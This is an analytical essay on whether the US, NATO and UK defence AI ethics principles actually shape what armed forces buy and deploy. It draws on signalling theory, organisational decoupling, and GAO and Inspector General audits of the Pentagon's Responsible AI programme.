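# Do published defence AI ethics principles change what armed forces buy and deploy?

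## What do the principles say, and where could they affect a purchase?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for office work, for sorting intelligence and, increasingly, for finding targets. The best-known American example is Maven, a project that began in 2017 and that picks out and identifies objects in imagery and video for military commands. By February 2026 the US Department of Defense counted 378 uses of AI in its organisation, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. (The present administration calls the department the Department of War; "the Pentagon" covers both names.)

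Since 2020 the United States, the United Kingdom, other governments and NATO have published ethical principles for military AI. These describe in general terms how armed forces should build and use AI, without specifying products or prices. They can change what armed forces buy and deploy only if someone applies them in the documents and decisions that make up a purchase.

### The three texts

The American principles began as advice from the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The board worked on them for 15 months, holding public hearings and a classified session to look for flaws in the draft, and reported in October 2019. In *AI Principles* (2019), the board stressed that it did not speak for the Pentagon. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted five principles on 21 February 2020, and the Pentagon published them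 three days later in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. They cover both combat and non-combat uses.

Esper's version differs from the Board's in small but important ways. The Board wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as for their development, deployment and use, but the adopted text omits outcomes. However, the Board asked only that "technical experts" understand a system, and the adopted text widens this to "relevant personnel", which can include the system's operator.

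NATO defence ministers agreed six principles on 21 October 2021 as part of the alliance's first AI strategy (NATO, 2021). The full strategy is not public (Montreal AI Ethics Institute), but the published summary contains the principles in full. They closely resemble the American ones, and Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, said this was no accident, in remarks published by the US Air Force's Air Education and Training Command. The UK Ministry of Defence published five principles of its own in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* in June 2022.

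| Subject | United States, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | United Kingdom, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | No separate principle; existing law is the stated foundation | Lawfulness: national and international law apply, including humanitarian and human rights law | No separate principle; existing law is the stated foundation |
| Human responsibility | Responsible: personnel use appropriate judgment and care and stay responsible | Responsibility and Accountability: appropriate judgment and care, clear human responsibility | Responsibility: clear human accountability for outcomes, with defined means of control |
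| Understanding and records | Traceable: relevant personnel understand the system; methods, data sources and design documents are open to audit | Explainability and Traceability: appropriately understandable and transparent, with review and validation | Understanding: relevant people understand the system and its outputs, by design |
| Bias | Equitable: deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Bias Mitigation: proactive steps, also for data sets | Bias and Harm Mitigation: covers other unintended harms too |
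| Reliability | Reliable: well-defined uses, with testing within them over the whole life cycle | Reliability: the same, with certification procedures | Reliability: demonstrably reliable, robust and secure |
| Stopping a system | Governable: ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate | Governability: the same, plus appropriate human-machine interaction | No separate principle; control falls under Responsibility |
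| Effects on people | None | None | Human-Centricity: weigh good and bad effects on everyone, including targets |

The three sets of principles share most of their content. The British list doesn't include the American commitment to an off switch, but it has the only sentence in the three that reads like a condition for deployment or use. Under that sentence, there must be clear lines of responsibility, and the officer answerable for a system should not accept it unless satisfied that he or she can control it. The British text is looser on records because it provides for the ability to audit "either the systems or their outputs", so on a narrow reading a supplier could keep its training data closed. NATO's extra principle, lawfulness, adds little because the law already binds its members.

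None of the principles forbids a type of weapon or sets a numerical standard that a system must meet. (The British policy statement does reject weapons that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement", but outside its five principles.) All three texts rely heavily on the word "appropriate". In talks on autonomous weapons in 2016, American diplomats defended the word, arguing that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. That seems right, but it also means that the principles settle very little until somebody decides what is appropriate for a particular system and writes it down.

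### One purchase, stage by stage

Suppose an army wants software that watches the video from a small drone and draws a box around each vehicle, with a label such as "tank" or "lorry". "Traceable" is a convenient principle to follow through this hypothetical purchase because it should produce written records. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, treats only "traceable" and "responsible" among the five American principles as unique to the Pentagon's mission. It recommends adapting the civilian standards agency's terms for the other three.

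Carnegie Mellon University's *Responsible AI* (2021), a set of training slides, connects the traceability principle's demand for transparent and auditable methods with two formats from civilian research, datasheets and model cards. A datasheet records where a data set came from, how its makers collected it and what it contains. A model card briefly describes what a model is for and how well it performs under various conditions.

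The purchase begins with a requirement, a written statement of what the system must do. The staff officers who draft it will ask for range, speed and a detection rate. To make the tool traceable, they would also have to ask that it store the video frame, model version and confidence score behind every label. This is probably the most important line in the document, because logging is hard to add later and testers mostly check what the requirement specifies.

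Then the government issues a solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid. Ours would require a datasheet and a model card and count them in the scoring. Otherwise a company that skimps on records can underbid one that keeps them. The Pentagon tried something like this in March 2020, within weeks of adopting the principles. Its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the lead office for AI, listed the principles under "Applicable Standards" in a solicitation and asked bidders to document how their product had addressed them. JAIC's *The DoD AI Ethical Principles* (2020) describes this as an initial step; the office still had to work out the criteria for judging the answers.

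A contract clause is a term that a party can enforce. For the drone tool, the useful clauses would oblige the company to hand over the datasheet and the model card, open its training records to government auditors, and supply a new model card whenever it retrains the model, with payment depending on delivery. Without these terms, the company can treat its training data as a trade secret, and the army knows only what the sales team chose to tell it about the tool. When the principles came out, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, JAIC's director, spoke instead of "non-obligatory language in contracts" that would ask companies how they planned to follow the principles, and told reporters that he was not suggesting enforcement at the beginning, according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020).

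Test and evaluation checks whether a system works as specified and under realistic conditions. Testers who have the datasheet might notice that nearly all the training video came from a desert in summer, and so test the drone in a snowy forest. Without the datasheet, they have to guess where the system is weak. They would also test the records by taking a false label from a recent trial and checking whether someone outside the company can establish which version of the model produced it, and from which frame.

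Fielding is the decision to give the system to operational forces. If the "traceable" principle affected this decision, officials would sometimes have to delay or limit fielding. The army might withhold the tool from a brigade whose operators had not learned that it mistakes farm machinery for armour, or allow it for reconnaissance but not for targeting. At the February 2020 briefing, officials promised that the Pentagon would not field capabilities that failed to meet the principles. Nextgov reported that they conceded at the same briefing that they had not yet defined what responsible AI meant.

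Use and monitoring come last, and with software they are ongoing. If the company retrains the model, or the army moves it to another region and another camera, last year's model card no longer describes the tool. If a crew strikes the wrong vehicle, investigators need to know what the software showed the crew. In its *DIB AI Principles supporting document* (2019), which explains the draft principles at length, the Defense Innovation Board observed that organisations often trace responsibility only after something has gone wrong, "when it is too late". It wanted suppliers, programme managers and commanders to establish who is responsible from the start.

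Real purchases are less orderly than this. For instance, an army that buys a finished commercial model is too late to require better training records and can only ask for what the seller kept and is willing to show. Governments also publish many solicitations and parts of some contracts, but few requirements or test reports and hardly any fielding decisions. A principle could therefore have a substantial effect late in the process and leave almost no public sign of it.

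### The ladder of instruments

Governments can put the same sentence into documents with very different legal force. The list below ranks these documents from weakest to strongest, based on American practice. Britain and other allies have rough equivalents.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Who can cancel it | Texts at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech or press briefing | Nobody, apart from public embarrassment | The speaker or a successor | The February 2020 promise on fielding |
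| Memo | The official who signed it, through the chain of command | The same office, with another memo | US principles (2020); US memo on carrying them out (2021) |
| Strategy or policy paper | The leadership, if it assigns tasks and checks on them | The next leadership, with a new paper | NATO principles (2021); UK principles (2022); US implementation plan (2022) |
| Directive or instruction | Superiors; inspectors and auditors can report breaches | The issuing office or its superiors, by formal revision | Directive 3000.09 (US, autonomy in weapons); JSP 936 (UK, dependable AI) |
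| Procurement regulation | Contracting officers; losing bidders, by formal protest | The agencies that wrote it, normally after public notice | None of the three sets |
| Contract clause | Either party, by withholding payment, terminating or suing | Both parties by agreement; each can waive its own rights | None of the three sets |
| Statute | Courts, and the legislature through its control of money | The legislature | None of the three sets |

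The principles all sit in the lower half. GAO traces the American ones to a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense. The British government's website labels the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, safe, responsible* a "policy paper" and notes that it dates from the Johnson government of 2019 to 2022. NATO's six principles are a promise among governments, and no NATO body can punish a member for breaking it, though the wording "Allies and NATO commit" sounds firmer. In the same summary, NATO calls the principles a "baseline" for its members and leaves existing national and international obligations unchanged.

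Documents with less formal authority can still matter. Inside a military hierarchy, a memo from the Secretary is an order, and one that includes names and dates may bind people more tightly than a vague paragraph in a directive. The February 2020 announcement's weakness is more its lack of detail than its formal status. In it, the US Department of Defense made JAIC the focal point for coordinating the work, but set no deadline and no test that a system had to pass. A later Secretary can also easily replace the principles. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which shifted the emphasis to speed, was also a Secretary's memorandum.

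Even a contract clause binds only the two parties to one purchase, and it protects a principle only as long as the buyer insists on it. For the drone tool, the most durable arrangement short of a statute would be a procurement regulation requiring contracting officers to include the record-keeping clauses in every AI contract. An official who wanted to drop the clauses would then have to change the regulation, normally in public.

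### The six tenets and the Pathway

The Pentagon's first serious attempt to attach tasks and dates to its principles came on 26 May 2021. In the US Department of Defense's *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (2021), a memo to the whole senior leadership, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the five principles and set out a programme under the name Responsible AI. It had six priority areas, the six tenets. Three of them correspond to stages of a purchase:

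- Requirements validation meant writing Responsible AI into all applicable AI requirements, including those that several services share.
- The AI product and acquisition lifecycle covered tools, policies and guidance for buying and managing AI systems.
- Warfighter trust covered training, and a framework for testing with real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.

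The remaining tenets (governance, a wider "ecosystem" of allies, industry and universities, and the workforce) concern the people and institutions around a purchase. Hicks gave a working council 120 days to recommend how to bring Responsible AI into acquisition requirements and supply-chain checks, and 150 days to finish an implementation plan.

The second deadline fell in October 2021. The Pentagon published the plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, in June 2022. FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) describes goals and estimated timelines under each of the six tenets. For example, the officials in charge of Responsible AI in each military service, command or agency within the Pentagon were to report good practices and system failures within a year.

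The plan contains 64 lines of effort, each with a responsible office, according to GAO, which later examined how much of it the Pentagon had carried out. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which replaced JAIC in 2022, was to supply central guidance and policy. The components were to do most of the work and find the people and resources for it themselves.

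## How can one tell a commitment from a cheap signal?

A department that didn't intend to change what it bought could have published a plan that looked as serious as the Pathway, with the same 64 lines of effort. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of problem as signalling since the 1970s, mostly in markets and international crises. Sociologists have a separate theory of why organisations adopt rules that their staff then don't follow. People who argue about the principles rely on both theories, usually without saying so.

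### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a message that the sender gives up nothing to send and that binds nobody, but it can still be informative. In the classic model by the economists Crawford and Sobel, which Trager (2024) summarises in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, talk can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer. So a programme manager who already wants reliable software may learn from a Secretary's memo that, for example, a request for more test time will find support higher up. An outsider who suspects that the Pentagon mainly wants good publicity learns very little from the same memo, because the Pentagon would have issued it whether or not it meant what it said.

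*Undermining Mental Proof* (2024), a paper on AI and cooperation, states that a sender's behaviour can convince an outsider only if faking it would leave the faker worse off overall.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal credible. They can sink costs by paying up front whatever happens later, as when a state mobilises troops. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, typically because voters will punish them for breaking a promise. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. Fearon said he was puzzled that this logic doesn't hold in every real case.

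Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes tying hands as commitment and sinking costs as signalling. The difference is important for arms purchases because a sunk cost is evidence of what the sender wants now, while tied hands change what the sender will do later, even if the sender was never sincere.

Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) expanded Fearon's two mechanisms to four, distinguished by when the sender bears the loss and whether that loss depends on the sender's later conduct. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 CSET brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applied the four mechanisms to AI and is the source of the examples in the last column.

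| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building testbeds and other test facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only for breaking its word | Public commitments to test AI models |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: the sender can offset the cost by its later actions | Investing in more interpretable models |

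Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find each kind of signal. For three of the four kinds, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and only a high cost raised credibility. The exception was reducible costs, which helped even when they were low. If that carries over to governments, the 15 months that the Defense Innovation Board spent on hearings and drafts should not impress a sceptic much, because the work cost very little by the standards of a defence ministry.

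Imbrie, Daniels and Toner define costly signals as statements or actions that would harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down. They list "unilateral AI policy statements" under tying hands, which would make the principles a costly signal from the day of publication. That seems too generous, because a public statement ties a government's hands only if somebody can see the breach and punish the government for it, and outsiders see hardly any fielding decisions. Similarly, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest in *Demonstrating Restraint* that American voters may not want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival state, especially if the United States gained by it. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's CSET brief does identify one possible penalty: a government that advertises its values exposes itself to charges of hypocrisy.

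### A worked example

Two hypothetical armies both want to buy the drone software. One wants traceable AI, and the other wants only a reputation for it. Being believed is worth 10 to either army, in units that could stand for money, time or goodwill. The benefit is realistic. Google dropped out of Project Maven in 2018 after protests by its staff, and in 2020 Shanahan, JAIC's director, said that the new principles were helping to win back the technology industry, according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*.

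Each army can issue a memo endorsing traceability. It can also sign a binding clause that includes the record-keeping terms already described and bans it from deploying the tool until the records arrive.

| Signal | Cost to the sincere army | Cost to the insincere army | Net gain, sincere | Net gain, insincere | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | Both |
| Binding clause | 4 | 15 | 6 | −5 | Only the sincere army |

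An observer who starts by thinking the two types equally likely still thinks so after reading the memo, because both would have sent it. After seeing the clause, the observer can be sure. In general, when both types gain the same benefit *B* from being believed, a signal separates them only if

cost to the sincere < *B* < cost to the insincere.

The clause burdens the insincere army more because the two armies have different plans. The sincere army wanted the records anyway, so it accepts only a somewhat higher price and some delay. The insincere army has to pay for records it has no use for, and then hold back a tool it meant to field regardless.

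This result holds only if being believed isn't worth too much to the army. Suppose the army badly needs the cooperation of technology companies, and being believed is worth 20. Then the insincere army signs too, for a net gain of 5, and the observer can no longer use the clause to tell who is sincere. The clause still does some good, since the army has to collect the records whatever its motives.

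Weak enforcement is a worse problem. Suppose that 5 of the insincere army's cost of 15 is certain and the other 10 falls due only if somebody enforces the clause, which happens with probability *p*. The expected cost is then 5 + 10*p*. With the benefit back at 10, the cost exceeds the benefit only if *p* is above one half, so an insincere army will sign if it expects officials to waive the clause more often than they enforce it. One therefore also has to ask who checks a contract and how often anyone enforces it.

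*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) warns that everyone wants the benefits of making an explicit promise without having to keep it. It recommends also looking at what organisations reveal unintentionally in their ordinary work. For an army, that might be what a programme office asks for in a routine contract that journalists are unlikely to read.

### Decoupling

The worked example treats an army as one person who is either sincere about the principles or not. Real armed forces are large bureaucracies, and a Secretary can be sincere while staff three levels down work as they did before.

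In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the standard account of how this happens. They argued that many organisations adopt policies, offices and programmes because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. Doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it improves the work. But general rules often fit particular technical tasks badly, and enforcing them strictly would cause delay and expose embarrassing failures. So organisations keep the formal policy for outsiders while daily work goes on unchanged, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Their examples are mostly schools and hospitals, but they also mention that a large defence contractor may be paid for following agreed procedures even if the product is ineffective.

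They also list symptoms: goals become vague, managers neglect implementation, inspections become ceremonial, and the organisation delegates the real decisions to professionals. The principles' loose wording and the Pathway's delegation to the components fit this list, but this is weak evidence. A department with hundreds of different uses of AI has legitimate reasons to delegate, and vague department-wide principles can coexist with strict rules at lower levels.

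Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan argue that it depends on people assuming in good faith that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and therefore not checking. Staff may even do good work informally, in ways the official procedure doesn't describe.

The spread of the principles is weak evidence that anyone changed what they bought, because Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in one field to have similar formal structures but quite different practices. The Washington Times (2020) reported the law professor Rebecca Crootof as saying that a key test of the American principles would be whether others adopted them. NATO and the United Kingdom published similar principles within two and a half years. That may matter for international law, which Crootof considered unclear on many of these points.

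### Four positions on the principles

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, worried in 2020 that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", because "appropriate" leaves so much room for interpretation. The Pentagon's motives strengthen the case that they were window-dressing. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) reported that the Board's draft was meant partly to reassure the public, and Shanahan openly acknowledged the benefit in dealing with industry. This resembles the memo in the worked example, which earns an army a valuable reputation while giving up almost nothing. But a sincere army would send that memo too, so neither the loose wording nor the motive can establish that the Pentagon was insincere. Shanahan said the wording was loose because specific restrictions would handcuff soldiers and soon be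 out of date. To show that the principles were window-dressing, a critic needs cases where they should have changed a purchase and didn't.

Others think the principles are real commitments that work slowly. Jorrit Kamminga, who directs the ethics division of a research firm, makes the best argument for this view in *More Than a Bicycle Brake on a Missile* (2022). He concedes that one could read the principles as ethics-washing, but argues that a public commitment forces the Pentagon to report on progress and answer for any gap between principle and practice. This is Fearon's tying of hands, with Congress, journalists and auditors as the audience. CNAS's *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019) had called the draft principles a milestone, but warned that they would need strong leadership, support from senior officers and more technical experts to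 have any impact. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) fits this view of gradual progress, describing a shift in defence organisations' publications from the "what" of AI ethics to the "how".

Saying that change comes slowly can excuse any lack of results. Meyer and Rowan list promising future reform as one of the ways organisations live with a gap between their rules and their work. In September 2022 Kamminga complained that there had been no public statements on implementation, overlooking the Pathway, which had come out three months earlier. The American principles are now more than six years old, and it is fair to ask for effects as well as plans.

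A third group holds that the principles restate existing law and engineering practice. Those who wrote and adopted the principles come closest to saying so, though they mean it as praise. The Defense Innovation Board wrote that it was building on the Pentagon's existing ethical, legal and policy frameworks, and Esper said that adopting the principles meant embracing the military's "strong history of applying rigorous testing and fielding standards". Engineers tested weapons for reliability long before 2020, and the Pentagon already had a directive on autonomous weapons from 2012. The argument is convincing for reliability but much less so for bias in training data or for records of how a model was developed, where older practice had less to offer. The 2012 directive also did not cover wider uses of AI, and where the law is unclear, as Crootof thought it was, there may be nothing definite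 to restate.

The remaining position, held by the Pentagon itself, is that the principles exist to speed up adoption. According to GAO, the department set up Responsible AI to make systems safe and trustworthy "with a goal of speeding AI adoption" within lawful and ethical limits. The idea is that commanders and crews won't use software they distrust, and companies won't sell to a customer their engineers are ashamed of. The UK's defence AI strategy of June 2022 similarly promised an approach that would "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI, and Kamminga objected that such sentences immediately weaken the ethics.

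He has a point, but principles meant to speed adoption aren't necessarily empty. Crews lose trust in software that fails, so an army that wants quick adoption has a selfish reason to test well. The problem arises when a principle requires work that takes time and adds no trust the army cares about, such as auditing the training data for a tool that crews already like. A department that values the principles only for speed would then have reason to drop the audit. This worry is more than hypothetical, because the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy put speed first and didn't mention ethical use, according to Defense One (2026).

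These positions can all be partly right. The principle that AI should be "reliable" may restate old practice, while the principle that it should be "traceable" may add a new requirement. An auditor can also use a text as a standard even if it began as publicity.

### The attribution problem

An army that tests its AI well may not be doing so because of the principles. Suppose it tests drone software in a snowy forest, discovers that the software misses half the vehicles, and sends it back. The "reliable" principle calls for this kind of test, but testers were taking equipment into bad weather long before anyone wrote principles for AI, and they might have done the same if Esper had never signed the memo.

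The Defense Innovation Board's supporting document unintentionally shows how serious the problem is. It has an appendix of about 14 pages on the Pentagon's acquisition and testing process and another on the law of war. Both the process and the law already existed, so a programme office could relabel its ordinary test report as Responsible AI and appear to have implemented a principle without changing anything.

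Documents can help to establish a cause. According to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, started an initiative in March 2020 expressly to build the principles into its prototyping and acquisition programmes. The date and stated purpose make it hard to argue that the initiative was unrelated to the principles, but they don't show whether the products changed. Showing that would require a comparison, for instance between AI purchases before and after 2020, or between an office that used the new guidelines and a similar one that didn't.

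One can also make the opposite error and miss a real effect. If a staff officer reads the principles and writes logging into the requirement at the start, nobody later has to reject the system for lacking it. The principles would then have changed the requirement without causing a dispute or delay, and probably without any public document mentioning them.

### Four tests

The most basic test is whether a rule or clause turns a principle into a definite duty that somebody can enforce. A mention of the principles in a preamble doesn't count. A duty counts for less if officials can waive it in private than if they must give their reasons in writing.

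Money and staff are harder to fake because a government has to keep paying for them, but it matters whether the posts are filled. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office responsible for overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. Quek's analysis suggests some caution even about filled posts, since a government can stop funding them unless something else binds it to continue. A fully staffed office may also spend its time on paperwork that is only for show.

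The most important test is whether a principle changed a decision about what to buy or deploy. An armed force might have rewritten a requirement, rejected a bid, or delayed or restricted a system, with a document or witness connecting the change to the principle. Such evidence would indicate both that practice changed and that the principle contributed to the change. Governments publish little about these decisions, so finding no examples is only weak evidence that there were none.

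Finally, a commitment should survive a change of leaders. Standard signalling models assume that the sender's preferences stay fixed, but Patell and Guest point out that decision-makers change and so do their aims. They call this the type shift problem. A signal that would be credible from a sender with fixed preferences may fail once people allow for a different sender later. Major weapons programmes often outlast the ministers who start them, so one minister's sincerity offers limited protection. A policy's name is a poor guide to whether the commitment has survived, because new leaders might keep the phrase "Responsible AI" and delete the logging requirement from a test manual, or do the reverse.

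## What did auditors find inside US programmes?

The most direct public evidence on whether the Pentagon has carried out its own programme is a GAO review published on 14 October 2026 (GAO-27-107837). A Senate committee requested the review in its report on the 2025 defence authorisation bill, and the audit took about two years. All ten components GAO surveyed had acted on at least one of the six tenets, often by setting up oversight on paper. But the central office meant to help them had few staff, and its coordinating council had stopped meeting for more than half a year.

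### Ten systems out of at least 378

GAO asked ten Pentagon components about one AI use case each, meaning a specific application such as software that recognises targets. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news summary of the review, lists five military services (the Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force and Space Force), two commands (Cyber Command and Special Operations Command) and three agencies (the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency). The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and GAO's descriptions of the cases were current to March 2026.

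Many of these systems were meant for serious military work, such as identifying targets on the battlefield, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). At least one case involved agentic AI, software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision.

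GAO warned that its results can't be generalised to the whole department. Its ten cases are less than 3% of the Pentagon's 378 reported AI uses, and even a random sample of ten would give only a rough estimate. If four of ten randomly chosen systems had a defect, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 12% to 74%.

CDAO officials told GAO that the figure of 378 was based on the data available and that the real total was probably higher. Outsiders can't easily check it because the Pentagon, unlike other large agencies, is exempt from submitting an inventory of its AI uses, as GAO noted in a report on generative AI. In 2022, GAO found that an early version of the Pentagon's own inventory left out classified activities.

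### What the components reported

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | Nine had established them in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to establish them in guidance, to varying degrees |
| Requirements | Four said that none of the system's requirements matched the six tenets |
| Monitoring after deployment | Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs; three didn't know |
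| Operational risks | Six had identified risks; four had not |

The answers about requirements matter most for purchases. Four years after the Hicks memo made requirements one of the six tenets, four of the ten officials could not identify any requirement that matched. This comes close to the evidence critics of the principles need.

One possible explanation is that some of the requirements are older than the memo. Another is that an office asked for reliability, good records and an off switch without using the Pentagon's vocabulary. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. That is a good reason for not knowing who will monitor a system in three years' time. It doesn't explain the requirements as well, because they normally come first, although experimental projects sometimes start without formal ones. Whatever the reason, the tenets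 seem unlikely to have had much influence on what these four offices asked for. They could still have had an effect later, for example in testing.

The four offices may not have broken any rule. Czyz said the Pentagon had signalled that its staff should implement the tenets, but that "it's not a department instruction". Her remark suggests that people at the Pentagon took the memo as strong advice rather than an order, so a busy programme office could postpone acting on it indefinitely.

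Six offices had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and four had identified none. The four may be more worrying, because finding risks before soldiers do is a large part of responsible development. Those offices may have had simple and safe tools, or they may not have looked very hard for risks.

The nine oversight bodies GAO counted are ones that components had established, or begun to establish, "in guidance", which means that a document provides for them. The count does not show how often they meet or whether they send systems back for more work.

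### Obstacles

Some components described obstacles to GAO. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on the separate networks that hold classified data. A team building a targeting system on those networks would have to work without these tools, even though targeting mistakes can kill people.

The Air Force, by contrast, responded that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or model characteristics. The army in the drone example would have the same problem if it bought its software without a right to the datasheet and the model card. An oversight board can't produce the missing records itself. In separate work on AI acquisitions, GAO found that Pentagon policy didn't require officials to collect lessons learned, which makes it harder for the Pentagon to learn from its mistakes.

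Officials also told GAO that they could do more with better access to people who know the Responsible AI guidelines, who were supposed to be at CDAO.

### The office at the centre

Under the Department of Defense's Pathway, CDAO was supposed to supply guidance on Responsible AI and to assess and track progress on it across the department. Its main means of doing this were a council and a small division of specialists, and by 2025 both were in trouble.

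The Responsible AI Working Council has been the permanent forum for people who work on Responsible AI since May 2021, but CDAO officials acknowledged to GAO that it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. They blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risks, both of which could arguably count as Responsible AI. Officials from four components said they had run into problems during the gap that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work under the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to find out what other components were doing while it built its own governance system.

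The council stopped meeting before the new administration took office in January 2025, though most of the gap came afterwards, so the change of administration can explain at most part of the lapse. Meetings resumed during GAO's audit, perhaps partly because of the auditors' questions, though this is a guess. GAO found that the council still had no charter setting out its members' roles or how often it should meet, and concluded that it "is at risk of lapsing again".

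Bot Mutiny reports that a 2023 resourcing memo authorised ten Responsible AI positions at the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 CDAO had filled only three of them, to serve a department with hundreds of AI projects. CDAO officials told the Government Accountability Office that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff during a restructuring. CDAO had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when the Pentagon moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

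The empty posts don't prove that anyone singled out Responsible AI. The Pentagon eliminated roughly 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, about a tenth of its civilian workforce, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth imposed a hiring freeze that February, according to Army Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (2026). A small office that lost people that spring would have needed the Secretary's personal approval to replace them. But cuts at the average rate would have removed only one person from a full division of ten, and CDAO had at least a year to hire before the freeze. It would help to know how many of the ten posts it had filled by the end of 2024. If it had filled eight or nine, the cuts and the freeze explain most of the vacancies, but if it had filled three or four, the division was understaffed from the start.

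CDAO also tracks progress on the Pathway. Its records showed that 29 of the 64 lines of effort were incomplete in April 2026, almost four years after the Pentagon published the plan. CDAO presumably regards the other 35 as done, which is more than one would expect from a plan that existed only for publicity. But the count gives easy and hard tasks the same weight. CDAO officials told GAO that one of the first lines of effort completed was for components to designate or hire Responsible AI leads. A component can do that quickly by adding a title to somebody's existing job, whereas changing how a military service writes its requirements takes years and will meet resistance.

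### Earlier audits

Auditors had been reporting similar problems for years. In November 2024 the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General, published an evaluation of CDAO's work on AI strategy and policy. The Deputy Secretary had set a deadline of 1 June 2022 for CDAO's chartering directive, the document that formally defines an office's authority. Two years after that deadline, the directive and its accompanying instruction were still drafts. Officials blamed the amount of coordination the directive needed across the department and a shortage of staff to handle policy publication. They also told the evaluators that the lack of policy had caused confusion about CDAO's responsibilities.

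These findings are only indirect evidence about the principles. The DoD Inspector General worried mainly that the Pentagon might miss the full benefits of AI, and much less about whether it was building AI ethically. The evaluators had planned to examine how CDAO buys and develops AI products, which would have been much more useful here. They dropped that part after seeing the state of the policy work, and said they would consider it for a future evaluation.

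CDAO produced the Responsible AI Toolkit under the Pathway to help project teams check their work against the principles. The auditors noted that CDAO describes the toolkit as a "voluntary process", so a manager who is behind schedule can skip it.

The evaluation also describes a working group on the Pentagon's 2023 AI adoption strategy, which met twice in spring 2024 with people from 44 organisations. So CDAO could convene people from across the department when it gave a subject priority. CDAO later gave the inspector general a finished implementation plan for the strategy, which settled one of the evaluation's two recommendations. The other concerned the directive and the instruction.

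CDAO issued its charter in November 2024, almost two and a half years late. Another document, that will define how the components' roles fit together, is still unfinished. In August 2026, Pentagon officials told GAO they expected to finish it by April 2027.

That document would satisfy the last open recommendation from GAO's March 2022 review of the Pentagon's AI strategies. The Pentagon agreed with all seven recommendations, and GAO lists the other six as implemented, mostly because the Pentagon produced documents. GAO had asked for guidance that defines outcomes and monitors accountability for AI work. It closed that recommendation after the Pentagon published a strategy with goals and guidance on developing and assessing performance indicators. Another recommendation called for a plan to bring users onto a shared AI development platform, the Joint Common Foundation. The Pentagon wrote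 a roadmap and later dropped the platform in favour of alternatives, but GAO still counted the recommendation as implemented. That was fair on GAO's terms, but it shows that a recommendation can be marked "implemented" without much change in what soldiers use.

The Pentagon has done less about its workforce. In December 2023, GAO reported that the Pentagon couldn't fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills. This matters because the Pathway left the components to find the people for most of the work. GAO made three recommendations, and the Pentagon only partially agreed. Officials argued that GAO had confused work roles with occupations, Brandi Vincent reported for DefenseScoop. GAO replied that it had followed the government's own guidance and that the Pentagon hadn't explained where the confusion lay. All three recommendations remain open, though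 GAO regards one as partially addressed. In its August 2024 plan, the Pentagon expected to complete one of them in March 2027 and said it needed more money. By September 2025, the Pentagon had given GAO no further information.

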